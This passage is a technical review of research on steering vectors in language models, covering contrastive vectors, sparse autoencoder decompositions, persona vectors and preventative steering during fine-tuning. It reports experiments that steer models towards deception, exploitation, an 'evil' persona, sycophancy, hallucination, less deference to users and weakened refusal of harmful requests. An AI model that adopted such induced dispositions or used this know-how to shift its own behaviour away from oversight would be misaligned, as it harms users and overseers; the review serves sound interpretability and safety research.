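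The default does seem to matter when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues computed vectors under one prompt and used them under another that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The more the prompt changed the unsteered log-odds, the worse the vector transferred, though the rank correlations were modest (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). Vectors computed under two prompts also had lower cosine similarity the further apart the defaults were, and this correlation was stronger (−0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen). Tan and colleagues point out that the poor transfer is inconvenient, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. But a prompt that changes the default also changes the text the model reads, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

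A direct test would plot the effect of steering on each question against that question's unsteered log-odds, using several vectors and both signs. Both groups had already measured the necessary quantities. If the model's default behaviour matters, the questions on which steering backfires should be concentrated at one end of the plot.

### Fifty behaviours in free text

Multiple-choice tests don't show whether the separation between positive and negative examples predicts how well a vector steers longer answers. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing and talking like a pirate to narcissism and imitating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed each behaviour. The scores had almost no correlation with the separation (−0.045, p = 0.76).

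This doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Bas and Novak define separation in one place as the size of the difference between average activations, and in another as the difference between the two sets' trait scores. Unlike d′ and the AUC, neither definition accounts for how much the examples vary. Bas and Novak also measure success by the final score rather than the change from the unsteered model, so a behaviour that Llama shows by default could score highly even if its vector did nothing. This alone could hide a relationship between separation and steering success.

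The type of behaviour mattered more. The table compares steering with simply telling the same model to take on the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak infer that steering can change a disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. That is plausible, but steered answers also scored 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Incoherence probably harms an imitation of a particular scientist more than a show of neuroticism. Hallucination was more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, and incoherence may have contributed to that.

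As the coefficient increased from 1 to 20, most behaviours grew stronger, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A few behaviours, mainly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering. The detection score rises by |v|² with every unit of the coefficient, so past the peak, a detector based on v would give rising scores for a behaviour that was fading from the text.

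For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples used to compute the vector. With more examples, the vector, which is the difference between the averages, became shorter, but steering improved and the best coefficient rose. Random error makes such a vector longer on average, and using more examples reduces that error. Part of the rise in the best coefficient may therefore compensate for the shorter vector.

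## Does the vector contain the trait, or only a way of producing it?

A vector that reliably produces a trait may not contain it, because quite different vectors can have the same effect on what a model writes. To conclude that the vector contains the trait, researchers also need evidence that the model uses the same direction when it shows the trait without steering.

### Different vectors with the same effect

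Venkatesh and Kurapath state the problem mathematically. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from a longer or shorter copy of it, gives the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength. They argue that steering vectors are not identifiable, assuming only that the later layers respond smoothly to small changes, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of a trait to produce different activations, and that steering has some effect.

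For a small coefficient α, steering changes the model's logits by about αJv. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each logit changes per unit of each number in the activation. Suppose the later layers ignore some vector v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so infinitely many vectors have that effect.

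In the next example, an activation has three numbers. The log-odds of formal wording depend on the sum of the first two, and the log-odds of mentioning the weather depend on the third.

| Vector | Formal wording | Mentioning the weather | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = (2, 0, 0) | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 2, 0) | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 3, 0) | +2 | 0 | −0.32 |
| (2, 0, 3) | +2 | +3 | 0.55 |

The first three vectors have identical effects, although the second is at right angles to v and the third points partly away from it. The fourth has the same effect on formality but also changes the subject, so a researcher who measured only formality would wrongly count it as equivalent to the others.

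The argument has two gaps when applied to a real model. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and an activation only a few thousand numbers, so every direction could in principle affect the output. J also varies from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to have no effect on any of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of directions with no effect indirectly, from how activations varied over 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found meaningful variation in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 points can't vary in more than 199 directions, so at least 95% of the space would have shown no variation in any model of that size. A direction in which activations seldom vary also doesn't necessarily lack an effect on the output, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified this link.

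### How equivalent were the vectors?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, they steered with v, then with v plus a random vector at right angles to it, and compared the trait scores. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

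These random vectors had a length of 1. If v was much longer, adding a random vector to it would hardly have changed its direction, and the similar scores would be unsurprising. A separate test used random vectors as long as v and measured the change in the next-token logits. Adding the random vector moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. These vectors did affect the later layers, so they resembled the fourth row of the table more than the second.

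Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion, because the outputs under v and under a completely different random vector were even further apart. However, that comparison removes v as well as adding a new vector. If two shifts are unrelated and equal in size, adding one to the other should move the logits 0.71 times as far as swapping them, by Pythagoras' theorem. The ratios in Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73.

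In a test with new topics and genres, two traits had a d of about 0.7 on the original kind of prompt. The paper attributes this to noise in the classifiers for these traits. But noise increases the standard deviation, which is the denominator of d, so it should usually make d smaller.

Other work better supports the general claim that different vectors can produce the same behaviour. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from seven kinds of prompt worked about equally well on average, even though the cosine similarity between some of them was as low as 0.07. A 2024 forum post, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, describes hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors that all lead a model to write code.

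Neither result rules out a single underlying direction. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.26 with the same direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is only 0.07. The vectors from different prompts may therefore share a component that represents the behaviour, with the rest coming from the wording of the prompts. This is a less likely explanation for 800 orthogonal vectors. Their squared cosines with any one direction can't add up to more than 1, so a typical cosine would be at most 0.035. A vector with that cosine would have to be about 28 times as long as one pointing along the underlying direction to push equally far along it. Either the vectors were very long or the model has many ways of producing code.

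### What would make the vector unique?

The contrastive recipe gives only one vector for a given set of examples. If formal and casual texts differ only in the first number of the activation, it gives (2, 0, 0) and no other vector in the table. The non-identifiability argument is about inferring the model's representation from its outputs. Activations from natural examples provide information that outputs lack, but those examples usually differ in several ways, so the vector mixes those differences.

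*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes what is needed to separate such a mixture. Suppose a method has learned two vectors, one equal to formality plus politeness and the other to formality minus politeness. Together they contain all the information about both concepts, but steering with either changes both. When only the order and length of the learned vectors remain uncertain, each vector changes one concept, but if the vectors may still be mixed, each could change every concept. To undo the mixing, a researcher needs pairs of examples that differ in a single concept, for every concept. Pairs that differ only in formality would show that half the sum of the two learned vectors is the formality vector.

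Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest three other constraints: that concepts vary independently, that only a few differ in any one example, or that the right vector has the same effect across different kinds of data. They didn't test whether any of these recovers a unique vector.

### One vector for four tasks

A single direction can also produce several behaviours. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used gradient descent to find one vector that steers a language model towards four tasks, each at a different coefficient. One task was to write with negative sentiment. He also found two vectors that each steer towards one task, while their sum steers towards a third task unrelated to either.

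These results show that two common assumptions, which Hewitt takes from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic, don't hold for every direction. One is that a longer vector means more of the same feature, and the other is that adding two vectors combines their features. So a direction can have different meanings at different strengths.

Hewitt attributes the results to highly non-linear processing in the later layers. Some of this behaviour is possible even if steering changes every logit linearly. Suppose three words start with equal logits, and two vectors change them as follows.

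| Vector | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | +4 | 0 | +3 |
| v₂ | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| v₁ + v₂ | +4 | +4 | +6 |

The first vector makes A the most likely word, the second makes it B, and their sum makes it C. Both vectors raised C's logit, but a researcher looking only at the most likely word wouldn't have seen this. Similarly, a word that starts with a lower logit can become the most likely at a higher coefficient if its logit rises faster. Whole tasks are more complicated than single words, so this may not be how Hewitt's vectors work. Recording the logits across the full range of coefficients would show how much of the effect needs a non-linear explanation.

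The more serious limitation is that Hewitt trained these vectors to have several effects, so they show that such directions exist, but not that the average difference between natural examples is likely to be one of them. He anticipates this objection and replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, that vectors found by gradient descent steer better, and that anyone who thinks contrastive vectors are more natural should define "natural" precisely. Asking for a definition is fair, but better steering isn't evidence of naturalness, because a search for whatever changes the output can use combinations of numbers that ordinary text never produces. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and objects only to relying on this without testing it.

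A vector can also have different effects at different strengths without being trained for several purposes. Yap made a vector for eagerness to use tools and tested it in the 50 agent scenarios. At a coefficient of 2, the share of scenarios with no tool call rose from 38% to 58%. At 3, it fell to 26%, and the model made over four calls per scenario, 88% of them web searches. The vector added at 3 was almost 13 times the typical size of an activation, so this result is weak evidence about moderate steering.

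### Five vectors and one disposition

Yap's main result is that vectors for five agentic traits (autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference) had much the same effect on behaviour. For each trait, Yap trained a classifier on sparse autoencoder features to separate prompts that called for the trait from prompts that discouraged it, then converted the classifier's weights into a steering vector. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d at a coefficient of 2.

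| Vector | Avoids asking the user | Makes other tool calls | Measure of its own trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +1.00 | +0.94 |
| Tool use | +0.68 | +0.62 | +0.62 |
| Persistence | +1.29 | +0.25 | −0.52 |
| Risk-taking | +1.29 | +0.26 | +0.40 |
| Deference | +0.52 | +0.75 | −0.52 |

Every vector made the model ask the user less, and two of them weakened the trait they were named after. No vector had its largest effect on its own trait alone. Yet the vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, with no cosine above 0.09. Most came from different layers, however, which makes the cosines hard to interpret. Yap concludes that the five traits reduce to one "agency axis" in behaviour, from deferring to acting alone, and that several directions in the model can move behaviour along it.

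The effects were less similar than the measurements suggest. Yap scored autonomy by whether the model never asked the user and deference by whether it ever did, so one score is the reverse of the other. The model also asked by default, so disruption alone could make it ask less. The persistence and risk-taking vectors have identical first figures, which suggests that the model stopped asking altogether under both. So few other tool calls replaced the questions that this looks more like disruption than agency.

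The case for a shared disposition is stronger for the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors, which made the model do more by other means. But these vectors weren't interchangeable. At their best settings, code execution made up 48% of tool calls with the autonomy vector, 15% with the deference vector and only 5% with the tool-use vector. A vector's name, which comes from the examples, is therefore a poor guide to what it does.

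The autonomy vector also worked only if Yap added it while the model processed the prompt. Adding it only then raised the average number of other tool calls from 0.30 to 1.16, but adding it only while the model wrote its answer raised it only to 0.32. Yap infers that the model decides before it starts writing whether to ask or act. If so, the vector influences that decision rather than making each action more autonomous.

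### Changing behaviour or self-description

If a vector contains a trait, it should affect both the model's behaviour and how the model describes itself. Berg and Lulla (2026) tested this in *Exploitation Without Deception* with the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They steered Llama-3.3-70B with sparse autoencoder features, which they chose in two ways.

For the contrastive method, the model answered 140 items from personality questionnaires, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. Berg and Lulla picked the three features that differed most between the two sets of answers. For the semantic method, they searched the features' text labels for words such as "narcissistic" and took the three best matches. The two methods had no feature in common. Berg and Lulla then gave the model a standard self-report questionnaire and 12 new situations, such as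 whether to claim credit for a team's work. Both used a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores for darker answers. The model also judged 20 moral dilemmas about harmful acts that brought a small benefit in half the cases and a large one in the rest.

| Condition | Self-report | New situations | Harm endorsed: small / large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% / 20% |
| Contrastive features, +0.4 | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% / 50% |
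| Contrastive features, −0.4 | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% / 36% |
| Semantic features, +0.4 | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% / 56% |
| Prompt asking for a Machiavellian character | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% / 50% |

Berg and Lulla conclude that contrastive features change both self-description and behaviour, whereas semantic features change only self-description. This fits the first two columns of scores and would mean that a feature can represent talk about narcissism without making the model act narcissistically.

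These results call for caution, partly because "behaviour" here also means a number that the model gives on a questionnaire. The reported effect size for the new situations, 10.62, is so large because five repetitions of the same test gave nearly identical scores. The actual rise was 0.77 points. Berg and Lulla chose the number of features and the coefficient by searching on the same two tests, apparently with the contrastive features, and reused those settings for the semantic ones. Most importantly, the semantic features raised the endorsement of harm about as much as the contrastive ones did at the same coefficient. The negative coefficient was meant to make the model kinder but also raised endorsement of harm, so the dilemmas may partly measure disturbance to the model. Even so, the dilemma results don't support the claim that the semantic features changed only the model's self-description.

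At −0.4, neither main score changed significantly. The score for the new situations had little room to fall, because it was already close to the minimum at 1.38 without steering. The self-report average had room to fall, but while Machiavellianism fell from 3.00 to 2.64 and psychopathy from 1.65 to 1.43, narcissism rose to 3.47. A null result after subtraction can therefore mean that the behaviour was nearly absent by default, or that the vector contains several components whose effects cancel out. In either case, the null result is not evidence that the features are unrelated to the trait.

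The steered model became more exploitative but no more deceptive. Berg and Lulla suggest that the two behaviours depend on separate mechanisms. Their main deception game couldn't have shown this, because even prompting the model to play a Machiavellian character left its answers unchanged.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several tasks and steering methods, that the autoencoder features with the highest contrast scores are not the most effective set for steering. One reason is that an autoencoder can split a concept among several similar features, so a short list of the highest-scoring ones leaves some of the concept out.

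### Reading a vector with a sparse autoencoder

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows that feeding a steering vector directly to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reveal what the vector contains. An SAE lists features whose directions should add up to the vector it is given. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi computed a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B, then fed both it and a vector of zeros to an SAE made for that model's activations. The two lists of features were almost the same. Four of the top five features were in both lists, and the top feature had a value of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zeros.

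The cause is the common offset that subtraction removes. An SAE computes the value of each feature roughly as

value = max(0, w·a + b)

where a is the activation, w is the feature's detector and b is a constant. The model's ordinary activations all share a component that makes w·a strongly negative for the top feature. During training, the SAE acquires a large positive b to cancel it, so that the feature is normally inactive. A contrastive vector lacks the shared component, so b has nothing to cancel and switches the feature on. Making the vector as long as an ordinary activation doesn't help, because the component is still missing.

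The max(0, …) in the formula also prevents the SAE from representing negative amounts of a feature. Of the features active on either kind of example, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones, so the vector should contain negative amounts of them. The SAE outputs zero for these features, and may also activate a different feature in their place. For example, one feature was active on the negative examples, and another, rarely active on any examples, pointed in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.82). A vector with −10 of the first has +8.2 along the second, so the SAE's output included the second as though it were part of corrigibility.

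Mayne and colleagues proposed decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and then subtracting the results. This gives the SAE only the kind of input it was made for and allows negative differences. A version of this method has since become a standard baseline for making steering vectors. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracts the average feature values, keeps the largest positive and negative differences, and converts them back into a vector. But the new vector's features explain the original vector only if the two steer in the same way, the condition Mayne and colleagues set.

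Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead trained a small SAE on activation differences. They matched each token's activation in the positive set with a similar one in the negative set, took the difference, and trained the SAE to reconstruct these differences from 16 directions, using about four at a time. They removed the constant term from the decoder, so each reconstruction is only a sum of those directions.

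With biomedical questions as the positive set and general questions as the negative set, the separate directions in Qwen2.5-7B included ones for cell signalling, medical treatment, diseases and references to research. Steering with the mean difference brought out a different one of these topics, or something else, depending on the prompt. A judge model named the main concept each vector introduced, and in seven of eight comparisons these concepts were more alike for the separate directions than for the mean difference. In a control experiment, Hiramatsu and colleagues found that part of this advantage came from selecting the clearest directions.

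They also analysed an "unsafe minus safe" vector and found components associated with refusing requests. These components work against the effect that the vector's name suggests, and steering with the whole vector had little of that effect in most settings. This is strong evidence that a contrastive vector can be a mixture. It is weaker evidence about what the model represents, because the researchers named each direction by what steering with it did. Such names describe ways of producing an effect, and the content reading has to show more than that.

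Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, reports a much more negative result. If steering vectors encode concepts, their decompositions should contain the matching SAE features more often than chance. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which wasn't significantly above chance. The apparent agreement mostly involved features for formatting and syntax. The vectors that affected behaviour most came from gradient descent and were almost at right angles to the features for their concepts.

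The failure could mean that the vectors don't contain the concepts, that the SAE splits a concept among many features, or that its feature labels are wrong. If a decomposition feeds the vector straight into an ordinary SAE, the problems that Mayne and colleagues found would also produce a failure. Mixing known features into an artificial vector, some in negative amounts, would test whether the decomposition can recover them.

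### Generalisation and control by a few heads

One argument for the content reading is that many vectors generalise widely. A persona vector computed from a few dozen questions changes answers to quite different ones, which a vector that merely made certain phrases more likely shouldn't do. This is a good argument against the narrowest alternatives, but generalisation doesn't make a vector unique. If v works on new prompts, so does v + v₀, provided the later layers ignore v₀ on those prompts too.

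Tan and colleagues also found that generalisation is uneven for many behaviours. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) proposes an explanation for why the same vector works on one input and fails on another. On this view, a concept has a central axis, but whether steering succeeds also depends on position in a plane perpendicular to that axis, where only one sector is sensitive to steering. If so, the vector contains only part of what the model needs to produce the trait.

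A different reply is that steering works through specific parts of the model that also produce the trait without steering. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). They computed a contrastive vector at each point in the model and found that its direction changed sharply at one attention layer, then stayed nearly constant. They scored each attention head in that layer by the dot product of its contribution to the vector with the whole layer's contribution. The same three heads, which they call style modulation heads, scored highest for all six personas.

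Three results suggest that these heads matter.

- Adding the vector to any of the three heads strengthened the personas on questions that the researchers hadn't used to compute it.
- Steering only these heads did less damage to the text. With coherence held at 80 or more out of 100, the average humour score that Qwen could reach was 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream.
- When a prompt asked Qwen for a persona, setting the outputs of high-scoring heads in this layer and two others to zero sharply reduced the trait. Removing random heads didn't, and general knowledge and coherence held up.

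The last result matters most for the content reading because the researchers added no vector, so the model was depending on these heads to produce the persona by its usual means. The contrastive vector is therefore unlikely to work only by an artificial route, such as one that gradient descent might find. However, not every head whose output tracks a trait promotes it, since inverted vectors are exceptions.

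However, removing a head removes everything it writes, so the test doesn't isolate the vector's direction. The same heads also serve humour, helplessness and evil, which suggests they are a general channel for style or character rather than a store of particular traits. Izawa and colleagues found heads of this kind in several layers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so they are less localised in those models.

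The ablation result also has a simpler possible explanation. In this test, the system prompt requested a persona, and the heads may carry the instruction "answer as this character" from the prompt to the answer. Removing them would then stop the model from following the request, even if they contained nothing of the trait. The contrastive vector would be a copy of that instruction, which later layers turn into humour or malice.

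The ablation test can't show whether the heads carry the trait or only a request for it, because a prompt asked for the persona throughout. Researchers could distinguish the two by removing the same heads from a model that is empathetic by default, with no system prompt. If the empathy survives, the heads probably carry requests for a character. If it disappears while the text stays coherent, the heads are involved in the trait even when nobody has asked for it.

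## What do the changes made by fine-tuning show about what a vector encodes?

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, changes the model's default behaviour, so researchers can compare a trait vector with a real change in the default. When fine-tuning gives a model a trait, the default usually moves along that trait's vector, and adding the vector during training can prevent much of the change. But the vector accounts for only part of the change, and it can also affect behaviour other than the trait it is named after.

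### Measuring how far the default moves

If m0 is the default average before fine-tuning and m0′ the one afterwards, the movement along a trait vector v is

shift = (m0′ − m0)·v / |v|

In the persona-vectors paper, Anthropic measured this shift in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of each prompt, before the model began its answer. Some of the many training sets openly showed evil, sycophancy or hallucination, while others contained only mistakes, such as wrong answers to maths problems. Training on wrong maths answers could still make a model more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucinate.

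The correlation between the shift along a trait's vector and that trait's score after training was between 0.76 and 0.97. For shifts along a different trait's vector, the correlation was between 0.34 and 0.86. Each vector therefore tracks its own trait best, but the traits also tend to rise together, so a high correlation is only modest evidence that a vector is specific to one trait.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for the evil vector. Training on answers written in an evil character moved the model further along the vector than training on incorrect advice did, and made it more evil. The paper measured activations while the model was answering, which is less informative than measuring them beforehand, because a model that writes cruel sentences will have activations typical of cruel sentences, whatever made it write them.

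*Personality Vector* (2025) compared a model prompted to have a personality with one fine-tuned to have it. The cosine similarity between their activations was above 0.90 at every layer. As with the role vectors, a large common offset may account for much of this similarity, so the result is weak evidence that prompting and fine-tuning make the same change.

### Screening training data

Researchers can use the same vector to estimate how a dataset will change a model before they train on it. For each question, they take the average activation over the dataset's answer, subtract the average over the model's own answer, and project the result onto v. This projection difference uses the model's default behaviour as its baseline, so a polite answer scores near zero for a model that already answers politely.

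Anthropic tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with language models. Training on the samples with the highest projection difference produced more of the trait than training on random samples, and training on those with the lowest usually produced less. The pattern held after a language model removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining samples were not obviously harmful, such as requests for romantic role-play, which scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which encouraged hallucination.

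Screening of this kind covers only traits chosen beforehand, so it could miss a dataset that causes some other problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight trait vectors in Qwen3.6-27B to compare two kinds of training text that implant the same seven false facts. Only the sycophancy vector separated the two kinds of text on every fact, and the paper treats even that as an unclear sign of the misalignment it was studying.

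### Preventative steering

Adding the vector during fine-tuning, which Anthropic calls preventative steering, tests the vector's role more directly.

1. Compute the vector for the unwanted trait, such as evil, from the original model.
2. Fine-tune the model on the risky data while adding the vector to its activations.
3. Let training adjust the weights as usual, with the vector in place.
4. Remove the vector and use the model normally.

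Adding the vector during fine-tuning leaves the finished model with less of the trait than ordinary fine-tuning would. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. It says the model would otherwise have to change its weights, and so its character, to fit the data, and that the vector supplies this change instead, "relieving it of the pressure to do so".

The alternative is to fine-tune normally and subtract the vector whenever the model runs. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two approaches while teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Learning new facts can increase hallucination because, to the model, a true but unfamiliar statement resembles an invented one. Chen and Arditi measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

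| Method | Hallucination score | Accuracy on the new facts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | Above 20 | 93% | |
| Vector subtracted afterwards, coefficient 2 | About 20 | 37% | Substantially lower |
| Vector added during training, coefficient 1.25 | About 20 | 79% | Preserved |

Before training, the model answered about 6% of the questions correctly. Subtracting the vector and preventative steering both returned hallucination to its original level, but with subtraction the model lost most of what it had learned. This may be partly because the vector encodes a tendency to state things the model is unsure of, which the model also needs to state a new fact. Subtraction also shifts the activations of a model whose weights never adapted to the shift. With preventative steering, the weights adapt during training, and no steering is applied afterwards.

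### Relieving pressure or pushing back

Anthropic's explanation accounts for a model whose level of the trait stays the same, but preventative steering can also reduce the trait below its starting level. Suppose a model starts at position 2 along the vector and ordinary training would move it to 8, the position that best fits the data. With steering, training adjusts the weights until the model's own position plus the added push equals 8, so a push greater than 6 leaves the model's own position below 2.

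| Best fit to the data | Push during training | Distance from best fit at the start | Final position without the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 6 too low | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 too low | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | None | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 3 too high | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 too high | −1 |

The third row is the purest case of Anthropic's explanation, since the vector supplies exactly the change needed to fit the data. In the last two rows, the vector supplies too much, and the weights learn to cancel the excess. In the last row, the data wouldn't have changed the model at all without the vector.

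Chen and Arditi tested a case like the last row. They trained Qwen on its own answers, which would leave its default roughly unchanged. Training with preventative steering nevertheless reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to about zero. The training data created no pressure towards these traits for the steering to relieve, so the weights must have learned to oppose the vector.

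In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) examined training, mainly with the evil vector in Qwen2.5-7B. They measured the gradient, which shows what small change to an activation would reduce the training loss (the model's error on the data). Training on evil answers pushed the activations towards the evil end of the vector without steering, but away from it when the vector was added at an intensity of 2. The activations of the model trained with steering ended up 7.0 units lower along the vector than the original model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised them by 5.7.

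Preventative steering could also remove a trait that the model already had. Grant and colleagues first made a model strongly evil, then trained it further on the same kind of data. Its final evil score was 61 points lower with preventative steering than without it.

If the vector only supplied a change that the data required, adding it should make the data easier to predict. It did so at low intensities, with the lowest loss at 0.75. At an intensity of 2, the loss was higher than without steering (3.97 compared with 3.70), but protection was better. The final evil score was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. The invented example is consistent with this, because a push of more than 12 would start the model further from the best fit than no push would, but still leave it with a very low final position.

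However, the example also implies complete protection at the intensity with the lowest loss, and Grant and colleagues found nothing close to that. The model trained at an intensity of 2 was also much more evil than the original, even though it lay further from the evil end of the vector. The correlation Anthropic found between position and trait can therefore fail when researchers interfere with the position during training. The model must have learned some of its evil behaviour in ways that its position along v doesn't capture.

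Grant and colleagues tested this by changing the gradient at every layer, without using a steering vector. The table gives the evil scores after one round of training.

| Training signal along the evil vector | Evil training data | Ordinary training data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |
| Always away from evil | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Always towards evil | 96.1 | 97.7 |

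Forcing the signal either way along the vector had a very large effect, while doing the same along a random direction had almost none, so the vector's direction can control whether the model becomes evil. But removing the signal along the vector hardly mattered, so the model doesn't need that signal to learn the trait. The forcing was also drastic, since pushing towards evil cut coherence from 89.4 to 31.0, and continuing either push for longer made the model incoherent.

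### What does the vector supply?

Preventative steering supports the adjustment reading because its result depends on the gap between the model's default and the training data. The same vector can close that gap, overshoot it, or close only part of it, in which case training changes the weights to close the rest. Someone who knew only that the vector represented "evil" couldn't predict which would happen.

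However, the results don't rule out the content reading, in which the vector represents evil itself. Adding the vector during fine-tuning would then supply some of the evil, so training would change the weights less to produce it. The arithmetic in the invented example is the same whether a position means an amount of a trait or a distance from some other state.

Two results suggest that the vector encodes something more specific than a general disturbance. When Grant and colleagues replaced the evil vector with a random one of the same length, the model still learned 98% of the evil it otherwise would have, and with a sycophancy vector of that length it learned 95%. The direction can also still work after large changes in the default. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed persona vectors from pretraining checkpoints and could still use them to steer the model after assistant training. A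 vector that represented only a step from one starting state would be less likely to transfer.

However, what the vector encodes may not match its name. Grant and colleagues found that the evil vector also protected against learning sycophancy, cutting the final sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2 at an intensity of 5. The sycophancy vector gave little protection against learning evil, lowering the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4.

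In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found a larger mismatch. They fine-tuned three models on hallucinated answers while adding the hallucination vector at one layer, then measured hallucination and the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that the models answered.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, coefficient 3 | Hallucination score, coefficient 3 |
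|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The vector did far more to preserve refusal than to prevent hallucination, possibly because models usually hallucinate when answering questions that a careful model would decline. The vector could then contain a general willingness to answer, which the weights were trained to oppose. MMLU scores and coherence barely changed, so tests of general ability would have missed the effect.

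Each result comes from a single run, and the improvement did not extend to all unsafe requests. On another test, XSTest, the Qwen models still answered roughly 25% to 43% of unsafe prompts at the higher coefficients. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had badly weakened refusal before any steering, so the vector may mostly have prevented that damage.

### A difference that names its subject

A change from one state to another can have recognisable content of its own. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied a pure before-and-after difference, with no positive or negative examples of a trait:

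δ = h(fine-tuned model) − h(original model)

They ran both models on the same 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged δ across them at each of the first five tokens. They then steered the fine-tuned model with the averaged δ and also examined it with Patchscope, a technique that inserts a vector into a prompt where the model has been repeating words, then records which word it predicts next.

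The study covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on false facts, harmful advice, a secret word for a guessing game or, in one case, a love of cats. Between 20% and 80% of the words from Patchscope related to the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these words included "Culinary". When the researchers steered the model trained on a love of cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

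To check that they weren't reading too much into such results, Minder and colleagues had GPT-5 work out what each model had learned. A second language model graded GPT-5's description from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant that the description identified the broad subject, while a 4 or higher required details.

| Information available to GPT-5 | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
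| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

A difference between two states can therefore reveal what the change was about, even when measured on unrelated text. A vector can be an adjustment and still carry content, which weakens the contrast between the two readings. But the content here was mostly the subject of the training data. Knowing that a model learned something about baking is much less informative than knowing which false facts it now believes or how it will behave.

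Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting makes the difference so readable. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing "cakes" all the time. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's position along δ to the original model's position for the same text, changing nothing else in the activation. This made three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. It made Qwen and Llama better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant shift were a side effect of narrow training. In Gemma, the effect on ordinary text was no clearer than for control directions.

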